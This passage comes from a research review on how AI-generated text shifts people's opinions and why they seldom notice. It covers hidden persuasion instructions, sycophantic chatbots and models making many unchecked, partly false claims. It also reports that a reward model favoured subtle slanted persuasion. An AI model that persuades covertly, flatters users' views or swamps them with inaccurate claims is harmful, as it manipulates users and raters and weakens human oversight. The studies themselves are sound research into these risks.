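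People who detected the bias moved about as far as people who did not, with no significant difference in either task. If that is right, noticing a slant gives little protection against it. But only about 100 people detected the bias, spread over two parties and two slants, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Detection was also not randomly assigned. People may have become suspicious because the model pushed them especially hard, so detection might have reduced its influence on them even though they moved as far as people who faced less pressure. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge the limited statistical power and treat the result as a correlation.

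The researchers in all of these experiments deliberately made their models partisan, but Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, studied the leanings that models already had. In May and June 2024, when Joe Biden was still the presumptive Democratic nominee, 695 registered American voters discussed him and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. Another 240 wrote down their political thoughts without using a model. The researchers told the models to include their own "subjective thoughts" on the candidates' policies and to hide this instruction. They did not ask the models to persuade anyone, but all three models favoured Biden.

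After five exchanges, the voters' average leaning towards Biden had risen from 50.8% to 52.4%. Compared with the people who only wrote, the effect was between 1.5 and 2.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The paper's more striking figure, an increase in Biden's lead from 0.7% to 4.6%, comes from the same conversations. He began with 317 supporters to Trump's 312 and finished with 333 to Trump's 301. Thirty-six people changed sides or moved into or out of the undecided group. The lead grew more than the average leaning because it changes only when people move between these groups, and a small shift in leaning is enough to move someone who was almost evenly split.

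The paper has little evidence that voters did not notice the influence, although its title suggests they didn't. Potter and colleagues asked participants how far the conversation had influenced their leaning, which is the right question to test this. But they quote only some of the explanations and don't report how many people gave each answer, so we can't compare the measured shift with the reported one. Several of the people they quote noticed a good deal. One voter credited the model with "some great points about how Biden handles the presidency." A Trump supporter complained, "Your AI sounded like a democrat."

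There is also slight evidence that an obvious slant can backfire. Llama 3 was the most pro-Biden of the three models, but it moved Trump supporters least, raising their average leaning towards Biden from 6.8% to 7.6%. GPT-4, the least slanted, raised it from 8.2% to 11.5%. The order was reversed among the small group of undecided voters, with Llama 3 having the largest effect. Fifteen Trump supporters became more committed to Trump after talking to a model. These comparisons rest on about 100 Trump supporters per model, and the models differed in more than their politics. Still, the results would make sense if people reject an opponent's talking points when they recognise them but are more open to a milder version.

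### More claims than anyone can check

These shifts are modest, and most of the models are now old. A much larger project shows how persuasive newer models can be when asked to persuade. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), a team mainly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked by text to a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

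The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Many later returned for another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
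|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 14 |

No individual human persuader did better than the average AI conversation once the researchers allowed for chance. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

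The second-to-last row of the table suggests why. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while an AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They assigned this limit at random, so the result is good evidence that the rate of writing matters.

Hackenburg and colleagues go further and attribute the advantage to information. The limit cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This part of the evidence is correlational, and longer messages differ from short ones in other ways. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which supports the researchers' interpretation.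 They leave open why more claims work better. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument a particular person cares about, or people might treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

This seems to conflict with the trolley experiments, where a recommendation worked as well without an argument as with one, but the questions were very different. Someone deciding whether to push a stranger off a bridge already has all the facts, while most people know little about any given policy and so have more to learn from reading many claims about it.

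Much of what people learned may have been wrong. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. Participants almost certainly knew that their partner was arguing for a position, but they mostly failed to notice which parts of the argument were false.

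When the team contacted participants again after five to ten months, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. It was still detectable, unlike the human persuaders' effect.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all of these studies, researchers paid people to talk or write about a chosen subject. Most people don't use chatbots to discuss policy, so the experiments may be weak evidence of everyday influence. On the other hand, people talk to their usual assistant for months and may come to trust it, and a 14-minute conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot can't reproduce that trust. Until recently, there was little direct evidence on either point.

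Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service to find out. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and offered web search, voice and file uploads. Registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. In one group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version. At the end, one of those two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

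Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. The confidence interval runs from zero to 0.069, so the true effect could be zero or twice the estimate. Seven weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times the stealth estimate. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, Velez and colleagues estimate that stealth persuasion would have shifted 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%.

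The effect was small partly because basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, so the chatbot rarely had a chance to argue. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen, which raised the share to 60% by the end. The other 40% never encountered the subject, although all participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week.

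The scarcity of persuasive conversations explains only part of the gap. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who had at least one by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect on anyone else, its average effect on people who had a persuasive conversation because of it was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Even when persuasion occurred, it was brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

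Timing also put stealth persuasion at some disadvantage in the comparison. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas a stealth conversation could have happened weeks before the final survey. Among people with a natural opening for the subject in the last 24 hours before the survey, the stealth effect was 0.099. It fell to 0.059 when the researchers included the whole final week. The effect may therefore fade within days, but this is tentative because these people used the chatbot differently from the rest.

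The stealth version did not stay completely hidden. Compared with the control group, people who used it rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade, by a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The open conversation raised ratings of the chatbot's intent to persuade by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for stealth, but still changed many more opinions. These results don't show whether people noticed their own opinions changing, but they do suggest that secrecy matters less than getting someone to read a sustained argument.

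Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it hard to persuade its users both effectively and secretly, because more forceful arguments would be easier for users and outside auditors to detect. They also cite Anthropic figures showing that only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Mor Naaman, a co-author of both autocomplete studies, is more worried about small effects on a large scale. He told Science News that to flip an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania."

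The field experiment doesn't rule that out. A shift of 1% could decide a close race, and the uncertainty around that estimate ranges from a 1.6-point loss to a 3.7-point gain. The researchers also chose a subject on which they expected opinions to move easily, deliberately kept their instruction restrained, and did not train the model to be more persuasive. They did not test writing assistants either. Someone who uses autocomplete to draft a post about the death penalty has already raised the subject, so the assistant can influence them without the subject having to come up first. Still, this is the most realistic test so far, and it gives ordinary users good reason to think that a hidden instruction about one issue will seldom change their minds.

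### When reading the argument is the job

The failure of stealth persuasion in the field experiment is much less reassuring for raters. None of the participants was scoring a model's answers, so this is an inference from the reasons the persuasion failed. Ordinary users may never raise the subject, but raters have to read whatever appears on the screen, and the argument is usually the main content of the answer rather than a passing remark in a conversation about holiday plans. Raters also give a verdict within minutes, before the influence has had time to fade, and the verdict stays in the training data even if they change their minds the next day. Users who find a chatbot pushy can switch to another one, but raters who do so give up the work.

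A smaller test within the same project is closer to a rater's situation. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was either quietly favourable or balanced. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week stealth campaign, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The instruction was similar to the one about basic income, and the main difference was that participants had to talk about the subject.

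The laboratory figures don't apply directly to raters, because participants in these experiments reported their own opinions, while a rater judges whether an answer is good. A rater can give a persuasive essay a high score without believing it, or agree with its conclusion and mark it down for weak evidence. Raters may also have guidelines, reference material and practice in spotting errors, none of which the participants had.

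Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from the stealth conversations, generated new replies with the openly persuasive instruction, and used a publicly available reward model to score both the new replies and the original stealth ones. The stealth replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. If that reward model is a fair guide to human preferences, training on such scores would favour subtle persuasion over heavy-handed persuasion. Both sets of replies were slanted, though, so we can't tell from this comparison whether an honest, balanced answer would have scored higher than either.

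## Why do people fail to notice that they have been influenced?

Many participants in these experiments reported little or no influence, even though they had the persuasive text in front of them and researchers usually asked about it within minutes. Psychologists were studying this kind of mistake decades before ChatGPT, and they disagree about its cause. The cause matters in practice because someone who has forgotten her earlier opinion needs different help from someone who never argued with what she read.

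### Guessing at causes

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it, and many looked worried about the interviewer's sanity.

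Nisbett and Wilson argue that people have little or no direct access to how they reach a judgment. When asked for the cause, they look for something that would plausibly produce such a judgment. Someone asked why they prefer a stocking may therefore cite its weave and overlook the effect of its place on the table, which doesn't seem like a plausible reason.

These guesses can be correct. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a job application in which the researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then judged the applicant and said how each detail had affected their judgments. Their reports matched the real effects almost perfectly for judgments of her intelligence (a correlation of 0.94), but not at all for how much they liked her (−0.31). Outsiders who heard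 only a summary of the details were as accurate about intelligence and as inaccurate about liking. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

The strong version of this theory has serious critics. A reanalysis of the job application data found signs that the women had some access to their own reasoning, and Nisbett and Wilson concede that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. But much of the AI evidence can be explained by the weaker claim that people tend to overlook an influence that doesn't seem like a good reason.

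If that is right, people who read AI-written advice should credit the argument for their judgment and overlook the influence of the recommendation itself. The follow-up experiments on moral advice fit this prediction well. A recommendation without an argument shifted people's judgments about as much as one with an argument, and *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* attributes this result to rationalisation after the fact.

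### Forgetting the earlier opinion

People can also fail to notice that their opinion has changed because they misremember what they used to think. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell tested this in 1970 with a standard method for changing attitudes, in which people write an essay against their own view. People who feel they chose freely to write the essay typically move towards the position they defended, while those who were forced or heavily paid do not. Afterwards, Bem and McConnell asked participants to recall the opinions they had given a week earlier. Nisbett and Wilson recount that the control group remembered accurately, but the people whose attitudes had changed reported that they had held their new opinion all along.

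In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman surveyed high school students on 30 issues, including the busing of schoolchildren to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they put students who agreed about busing into groups of three, with a fourth student who secretly worked for the researchers and argued persistently against the group's view. Most of those who had supported busing came to oppose it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answers and reminded them that they would check. On average, the former supporters recalled having been opposed. None of the students said that the discussion had changed their position, and some thought it had supported their original view.

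A chatbot that argues against someone's view plays much the same role as the fourth student in Goethals and Reckman's experiment, so people's memories of their earlier opinions should shift in the same way. The best evidence involving AI is a small shift in people's recollections in the autocomplete experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, but that experiment had no record of what each person used to think. An experiment that records opinions weeks in advance could repeat the Goethals and Reckman test by also asking people to recall their original answers.

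The essay experiments may also help explain why autocomplete shifts people's opinions. A writer who presses the tab key has freely chosen the words, and essay writers change their minds under that same condition. Free choice can't be the whole explanation, because opinions also shifted among people who accepted none of the suggestions.

### Defending an answer they never gave

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg showed in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012) that people will defend the opposite of an opinion they expressed moments before. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page of the survey. When participants turned that page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of the statements underneath. Someone who had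 agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now saw her own rating next to a statement that it should be permitted.

The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. Participants failed to correct just over half of the reversals, and 69% of them accepted at least one. Many gave coherent arguments for the view they had originally rejected. People missed fewer reversals when their opinions were strong, but they still missed about a third when their original rating had been at the very end of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral views in general were no better at noticing reversals than the others.

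The evidence is mixed on whether forgetting explains this failure, which is known as *choice blindness*. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate how likeable they found 20 faces, then secretly altered three of the ratings by three points out of ten. Participants noticed about 40% of the alterations. Later, the researchers told them that some ratings were false and asked for the originals. People recalled the exact original in 43% of the cases they had missed and 52% of those they had caught, a difference that chance could explain. They gave the false rating in only about 3% of cases. Most of them evidently still remembered their own answer fairly well but had not consulted that memory.

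In *Self-delivered misinformation*, by contrast, when people had missed an alteration, 68% of their later answers on a memory questionnaire had moved towards it. The warning that some ratings were false may have helped Sagana and colleagues' participants by giving them a reason to distrust the altered number. Even so, their recollections drifted slightly towards the false ratings.

People may keep some trace of their original opinion even when they don't notice that their answer has been reversed. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, conducted in Argentina, people were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the change. Their voting intentions did not change. In *Depolarizing American voters*, by contrast, voters who received false feedback on their own survey answers came to see themselves as more open to both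 candidates, at least for the moment.

An equivalent case with AI would be an assistant that misstates a person's view while summarising a long conversation, or drafts the reasons for a verdict she has not quite reached. Going by choice blindness research, she would often accept the text and defend it. Autocomplete is the closest thing researchers have tested, but it is not very close, because writers see each suggestion appear and can refuse it. The more immediate lesson for raters is that a fluent written justification is poor evidence of how someone reached a score, because people can produce one for a score they never gave.

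### Other people, but not me

The psychologist Elliot Aronson told Nisbett and Wilson that he had questioned participants about their reasoning and found the answers disappointing. When he explained his theory, participants typically called it very plausible and said that many others had probably reasoned that way, but that they themselves had not. Psychologists call this pattern the *third-person effect*, the belief that persuasive messages sway other people more than oneself, or the *bias blind spot*, the tendency to see biases more readily in others than in oneself.

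In an experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, participants took electric shocks of increasing strength, some after swallowing a dummy pill that supposedly caused palpitations and trembling. Those who could blame their symptoms on the pill tolerated four times as much current as the others. Only three of the 12 people in that group reported having attributed their symptoms to the pill. When the rest heard this explanation, they typically found it interesting and thought it probably applied to many people, but not to them.

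If a cause seems implausible enough, however, people deny that it affects anyone, not only themselves. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present, and that they deny being affected by the others. Outsiders who heard the experiments described also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference to anyone.

In the trolley experiment, 80% of participants thought they would have judged the same way without the advice, and 67% thought the same of the other participants. We would expect this 13-point difference if people thought themselves harder to sway than others. But a flattering view of oneself can't explain most of the denial of influence, because two-thirds of participants didn't think the advice had swayed the others either.

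This explanation also predicts that general warnings will fail, because people will agree that AI is persuasive but assume the warning is for someone else. The warnings about biased autocomplete did fail, but the literacy message reduced political persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 people, warnings about a model's political bias also made it less effective at correcting misconceptions. People apparently do apply some warnings to themselves, even when the model is right.

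### Not bothering to argue with a machine

The explanations so far apply whether or not an AI system wrote the text. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that isolate the effect of believing that an AI wrote it. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise, with a partner who tried to change their mind. A language model wrote all of the partner's replies, but some participants thought the partner was a person and others thought it was a chatbot.

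People who thought they were talking to a chatbot disagreed less openly, used "but" and "however" less often, and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They were also more persuaded. Tomaino argues that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little chance of doing so with a machine. In pilot studies, many participants said that AI couldn't hold a real opinion or that its position was effectively hard-coded. Arguing back strengthens people's original view by making them think of reasons for it, so people who don't argue back lose that protection against persuasion.

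Tomaino and S. Jung tested this by changing the conditions. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading their partner, people argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. When they replaced the conversation with a one-way message, the AI label no longer gave an advantage. This last result fits the experiments on moral advice, where people read a fixed text and naming ChatGPT as its source made it no more influential than naming a human adviser.

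This doesn't necessarily conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues, who attribute AI's persuasive advantage to the amount of information it can supply. They compared an AI with real human persuaders, who write far more slowly. Tomaino used a model on both sides of the comparison, so writing speed can't explain the difference. Both effects could be present in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

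Arguing less explains why people are easier to influence, and it may also contribute to their failure to notice the influence. Someone who defends morning exercise for ten minutes and then gives in will probably remember giving in, while someone who only listened has no such memory. This link is still a guess, because Tomaino's account does not include a measure of whether people noticed their views changing.

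### Absorbing a bias from repeated answers

Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot found a similar willingness to defer to AI in tasks that involved no arguments. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 50 people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. They answered "more sad" 53% of the time, although the correct figure was 50%. An image-recognition model trained on their answers labelled the groups "more sad" 65% of the time. The model exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent, and favouring the more common answer is a good way to predict inconsistent data.

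A new group of 50 people then did the task with this model as a partner. On each of 300 trials they gave an answer, saw the model's answer, and could change their own. They had said "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the model, and 61.4% of the time by the last set of trials. The later figure counts only the answers they gave before seeing the model's answer for each group of faces, so they had absorbed its bias and were not just copying it. People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no such change.

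The researchers also switched the labels, telling some people that the AI's answers came from a human and others that human answers came from an AI. The table shows how often people changed their answer when their partner disagreed.

| Who gave the answers | Participants told it was an AI | Participants told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Other people | 31.8% | 11.3% |

The label mattered far more than who had actually answered. Tomaino's participants thought a machine was not worth arguing with, but these people may have thought it was better at the task. If so, it was reasonable to defer to it, but they still adopted the model's bias.

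Glickman and Sharot measured awareness of influence in a different task, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was drifting to the right. Participants worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one, and a biased one that overestimated by about 25 percentage points. With the biased algorithm, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, and with the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one (d = 0.57), but by the researchers' calculations, the two had influenced them equally.

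The measure cannot establish the researchers' conclusion that participants were unaware of the biased algorithm's strong effect. Participants ranked the influences wrongly, but they may well have acknowledged some influence from the biased algorithm. The claim that the real influences were equal also depends on treating a gain in accuracy and a gain in bias as the same kind of quantity. Participants had to decide on every trial how much weight to give the algorithm, so they may have thought the question was about that decision.

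Even so, Nisbett and Wilson would predict this mistake. A bad adviser, unlike a good one, is not a plausible cause of one's judgments, so people who are guessing at the cause will underestimate the bad adviser's influence. Neither task included written arguments, and it would be useful to know whether the same is true of them.

### Disagreement as a sign of bias

People may also miss a slant because they use disagreement to detect it. Rathje, Ye and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on American politics with 3,285 people. Some talked to a sycophantic chatbot that validated their beliefs, and others to a disagreeable one that challenged them. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, the first experiment covered gun control and used GPT-4o, and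 the second covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare and used GPT-5. Both also had a group that talked to a chatbot with no special instructions and a control group that discussed cats and dogs.

Participants saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. Yet the sycophantic chatbot also changed their attitudes, making them more extreme and more certain. The third experiment, which used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, separated the effects of validation from those of facts. One-sided facts caused most of the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

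The autocomplete experiment shows a weaker version of this pattern, since most people who disagreed with the assistant still thought its suggestions reasonable. One possible reason is that Jakesch and colleagues asked after the writing task, when some people had already moved towards the assistant's position and its suggestions would have looked more balanced to them. If so, people are less likely to notice an argument's slant once it has persuaded them.

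### Which explanations the evidence can separate

Forgetting an earlier answer can't explain the trolley result, because participants read the advice before giving any judgment. The judgments they said they would have made without the advice still leaned towards it. Memory probably matters more when people already have an opinion, as many do about social media or busing.

Failing to argue back can't be the only explanation either, because the face and dot tasks contained no arguments. People still absorbed a bias in both tasks, and in the dot task they misjudged which algorithm had influenced them most. A preference for agreement explains why people miss a slant toward their own view, but not why so many accepted a text that went against it.

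The other explanations are harder to separate because they all lead to the same answer on a questionnaire. A participant who says "I would have judged the same way" may be guessing at causes, defending an answer because it is now hers, or assuming that advice only sways other people. The outsider test from 1977 would help. Researchers could describe the trolley experiment to people who had not taken part and ask them to predict its effect. If their predictions matched the participants' reports, the participants need not have relied on anything more than a general theory of how advice works.

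Each explanation implies a different safeguard. If people forget their first judgment, it makes sense to record it before they read the AI's argument. The argument might still influence them, as advice did when Landes and colleagues recorded first judgments, but the record would show any change.

If people don't argue back, someone needs to supply the counterargument, and the model whose argument they are judging may be the wrong source. MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a language model's suggestions for a business case. The model defended its original answer more strongly as they pushed harder. A separate model or a colleague assigned to argue the opposite side might do better.

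If people are mostly guessing at what caused their judgments, neither remedy will make their reports of influence reliable. An organisation would then have to measure the influence by randomly varying the arguments its judges see and comparing their verdicts.

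## How strong is the evidence that the influence goes unnoticed?

The evidence that AI-written text influences people is much stronger than the evidence that they don't notice the influence. Random assignment gives good evidence that the texts changed people's judgments, but researchers can't randomly assign awareness. They have to ask people about it, and different questions can produce opposite answers.

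### Four ways to measure noticing

| What researchers ask | What the answer tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Was the tool biased? | Whether people see the slant | Some people call any chatbot biased |
| Did it influence you? | Whether people see that their view changed | People may answer by restating their view |
| Would you have judged the same way without it? | Whether a group underestimates the change | It can't identify which individuals are wrong |
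| How convincing was each chatbot? | None of these directly | People can find a chatbot convincing whether or not they notice its influence |

For comparison, Velez and colleagues asked people who had used an ordinary chatbot the same questions about bias. Users of the stealth version rated it only 0.12 standard deviations more biased. The difference was 1.28 standard deviations between people who had an openly persuasive conversation and people who chatted about impressions of autumn. People can evidently see a heavy slant, and the comparison was sensitive enough to detect a faint one. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, so ordinary users would probably notice less.

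Researchers can also ask people which side a text took and check their answers against the text. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that the stance participants perceived in an AI's responses differed noticeably from the stance the responses took. This is a stricter test than asking about bias, since someone can call a text biased and still be wrong about which side it favors.

Much of the evidence on autocomplete rests on the second question, whether the tool influenced people. *Reactive Writers* (2026) adds interviews with 19 people who had written with an AI assistant, along with an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. The writers did not notice the assistant's influence and felt in full control because they could always edit the final text. But they often read suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, and then elaborated on what the assistant had proposed.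 Editing gives writers real control over the text, but it doesn't show them what they would have written without the assistant.

Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, show that asking people directly how something influenced them can produce very misleading answers. Americans read about Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator accused of sexual harassment. When asked how the accusation had affected their support for him, 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. But in an experiment where only some people read about the accusation, it lowered Republicans' support by about two points on a seven-point scale and had almost no effect on Democrats, who presumably were unlikely to vote for him anyway. The survey had only 417 respondents, split between several versions of the questions, so the exact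 figures are uncertain.

The Democrats had apparently used a question about change to say that they disliked Cornish. The direct question gave the wrong direction of change in 12 of 20 comparisons, which covered ten pieces of information and two parties. Something similar may have happened in the autocomplete experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. People who already shared the assistant's opinion were more likely to say it had inspired or changed their thinking, although they had less room to move towards it. Some of them may have meant only that they agreed with it. Likewise, people who say they weren't influenced may sometimes mean that they are sure of their view.

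Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their opinion, then asking them to answer again as if they had never seen the information. These hypothetical answers gave the wrong direction in only three of the 20 comparisons. In two of those three, according to the paper's *Errata*, the real and estimated effects were both too close to zero for the direction to mean much. People still misjudged the size of some effects. In the Cornish test, Republicans' answers implied that the accusation had lowered their support for him by 1.07 points, about half the real loss. Democrats' answers implied a loss of 0.49 points, but their real loss was practically zero. People can therefore overestimate or underestimate an influence, and these errors are not specific to AI.

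Krügel and colleagues used a slightly different version of this method in the trolley experiment. They asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, rather than asking them to answer the dilemma again. A participant could say yes to stand by her answer, which is also a problem with the direct question. Hypothetical answers did well in Graham and Coppock's tests, but that result therefore only partly applies here.

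The weakest of the four methods is comparing how convincing two chatbots seemed, as Teng and colleagues did in their two-week study. Even a rating that perfectly tracked a message's effect would not show whether readers knew that the message had changed their minds. Researchers disagree about whether such ratings track the effect at all. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* describes this debate and cites recent experiments in which the ratings did track it. Teng and colleagues' sample was also small. With 53 people, a study would miss a true difference of less than about 0.4 standard deviations more than one time in five, so participants may have seen some difference between the chatbots despite the similar ratings.

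### What the trolley numbers show

The best-known figure in this research is that 80% of people in the trolley experiment thought they would have judged the same way without the advice. To tell how many of them were wrong, we need to know how many people's judgments the advice changed.

Take the bridge dilemma with advice from ChatGPT, where approval of pushing was 63% in one group and 25% in the other, an influence gap of 38 percentage points. Let n be the unknown percentage who would have approved without any advice. If n lies between 25 and 63, advice to push raised approval by 63 − n points and advice not to push lowered it by n − 25 points. The average shift is:

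[(63 − n) + (n − 25)] / 2 = 38 / 2 = 19 points

If nobody moved against the advice, it changed the verdicts of 19% of people, on average. If everyone had correctly reported whether it changed their verdict, 81% would have said they would have judged the same way without the advice. The actual figure was 80%, which on its own is no evidence that people underestimated the influence.

The close match is partly a coincidence, because the 80% figure combines both dilemmas and both sources of advice, and the gaps varied in size. For example, when advice on the bridge dilemma came from a moral advisor, the gap was 55 points, which implies an average shift of 27.5 points.

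Nineteen is also a minimum, because it is a net figure. If advice to push put off five people in a hundred who would otherwise have approved, it must have won over 24 others. Movement in both directions seems to be common. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, participants switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases, strengthened a belief that the AI supported in 28.7%, and weakened a belief that it opposed in 9.0%. They moved away from the AI's position in 19.3% of cases and did not change in 22.1%. Some of the movement away from the AI is probably ordinary inconsistency between two answers to the same question. A study that reported only the average shift would not show how many people moved in each direction.

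The main evidence that people underestimated the advice's influence is that the judgments they said they would have made without it still differed according to which advice they had read. If they had fully accounted for its influence, that gap would have been about zero. Among people advised by ChatGPT, it was not detectably smaller than the gap in their actual judgments.

That last result has an odd implication. Suppose a fifth of the people ChatGPT advised about the bridge said they would have judged differently without the advice, and the gap still stayed at exactly 38 points. Then for every person the advice persuaded, another must have gone against it and said she would have agreed with ChatGPT if she had never read the advice. Some people do react against advice, but careless answers or confusion about the question seem a likelier explanation for so many.

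The gap may also have shrunk without the researchers detecting it. If a random fifth of people in each group had said they would have judged differently, the gap would have fallen from 38 points to about 23. The groups averaged about 96 people, so the researchers could have missed a fall of that size. We can be fairly confident that the people in this analysis failed to account for at least some of the influence, but much less confident that they accounted for none of it. Both conclusions are less certain because 59% of recruits were excluded after reading the advice.

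### Could the participants be right about themselves?

Most people who say "I would have thought so anyway" can be right even if not all of them are. Suppose that 44% of people would approve of pushing without advice, which is the midpoint between 25% and 63%, and that nobody moves against the advice. Of every 100 people who read advice to push, 63 approve, and 44 of those would have approved anyway. If all 63 say they would have, each has about a 70% chance of being right, but 19 are wrong, and the experiment can't identify which 19. People who deny being influenced may therefore be making a sensible guess about themselves, even when their answers can't all be true.

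Another defence is that someone persuaded by a good reason can rightly call the resulting view her own. This is a strong objection to asking people whether a text influenced them, because "no" may mean only that they thought it through and made up their own minds. It is a much weaker objection to asking whether they would have judged differently without the text, because someone convinced by an argument she had never considered should answer "probably". She can take full responsibility for her view and still know where it came from. One participant in Venerina and colleagues' experiment, for example, acknowledged a hint from the AI but felt that the authorship was hers.

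Persuasion by good reasons also seems to explain little of the trolley result. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, a recommendation without an argument influenced people's judgments about as much as one with an argument. Following advice without hearing the reasons can be reasonable, but people who do so deliberately should be able to report it.

The defence is more plausible for political conversations, where people often learn something. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations shifted attitudes more in the conditions where participants said they had learned more. The correlation was 0.87 across 15 randomly assigned conditions, and 0.85 in a second study. This is the best evidence that people have at least some sense of which AI conversations are influencing them.

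The correlation doesn't show that people know how large the effect is. If everyone recognised only half of the influence on them, it would be just as high. It also compares averages for whole conditions, which can correlate even if individuals are often wrong about themselves. Reported learning did not predict changes in behaviour, such as signing a petition (a correlation of −0.16 in the second study, which chance could easily explain). Feeling that one has learned something is a poor test of whether the reasons were good, since in Hackenburg and colleagues' debates false claims were as closely associated with that feeling as true ones.

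Some participants may also guess what the researchers want and change their answers to please them, but this can't easily explain shifts that last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a model. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, when few people would have had much reason to keep pretending. Someone who was only pretending would also know her real opinion, and could give it when asked how she would have judged without the advice.

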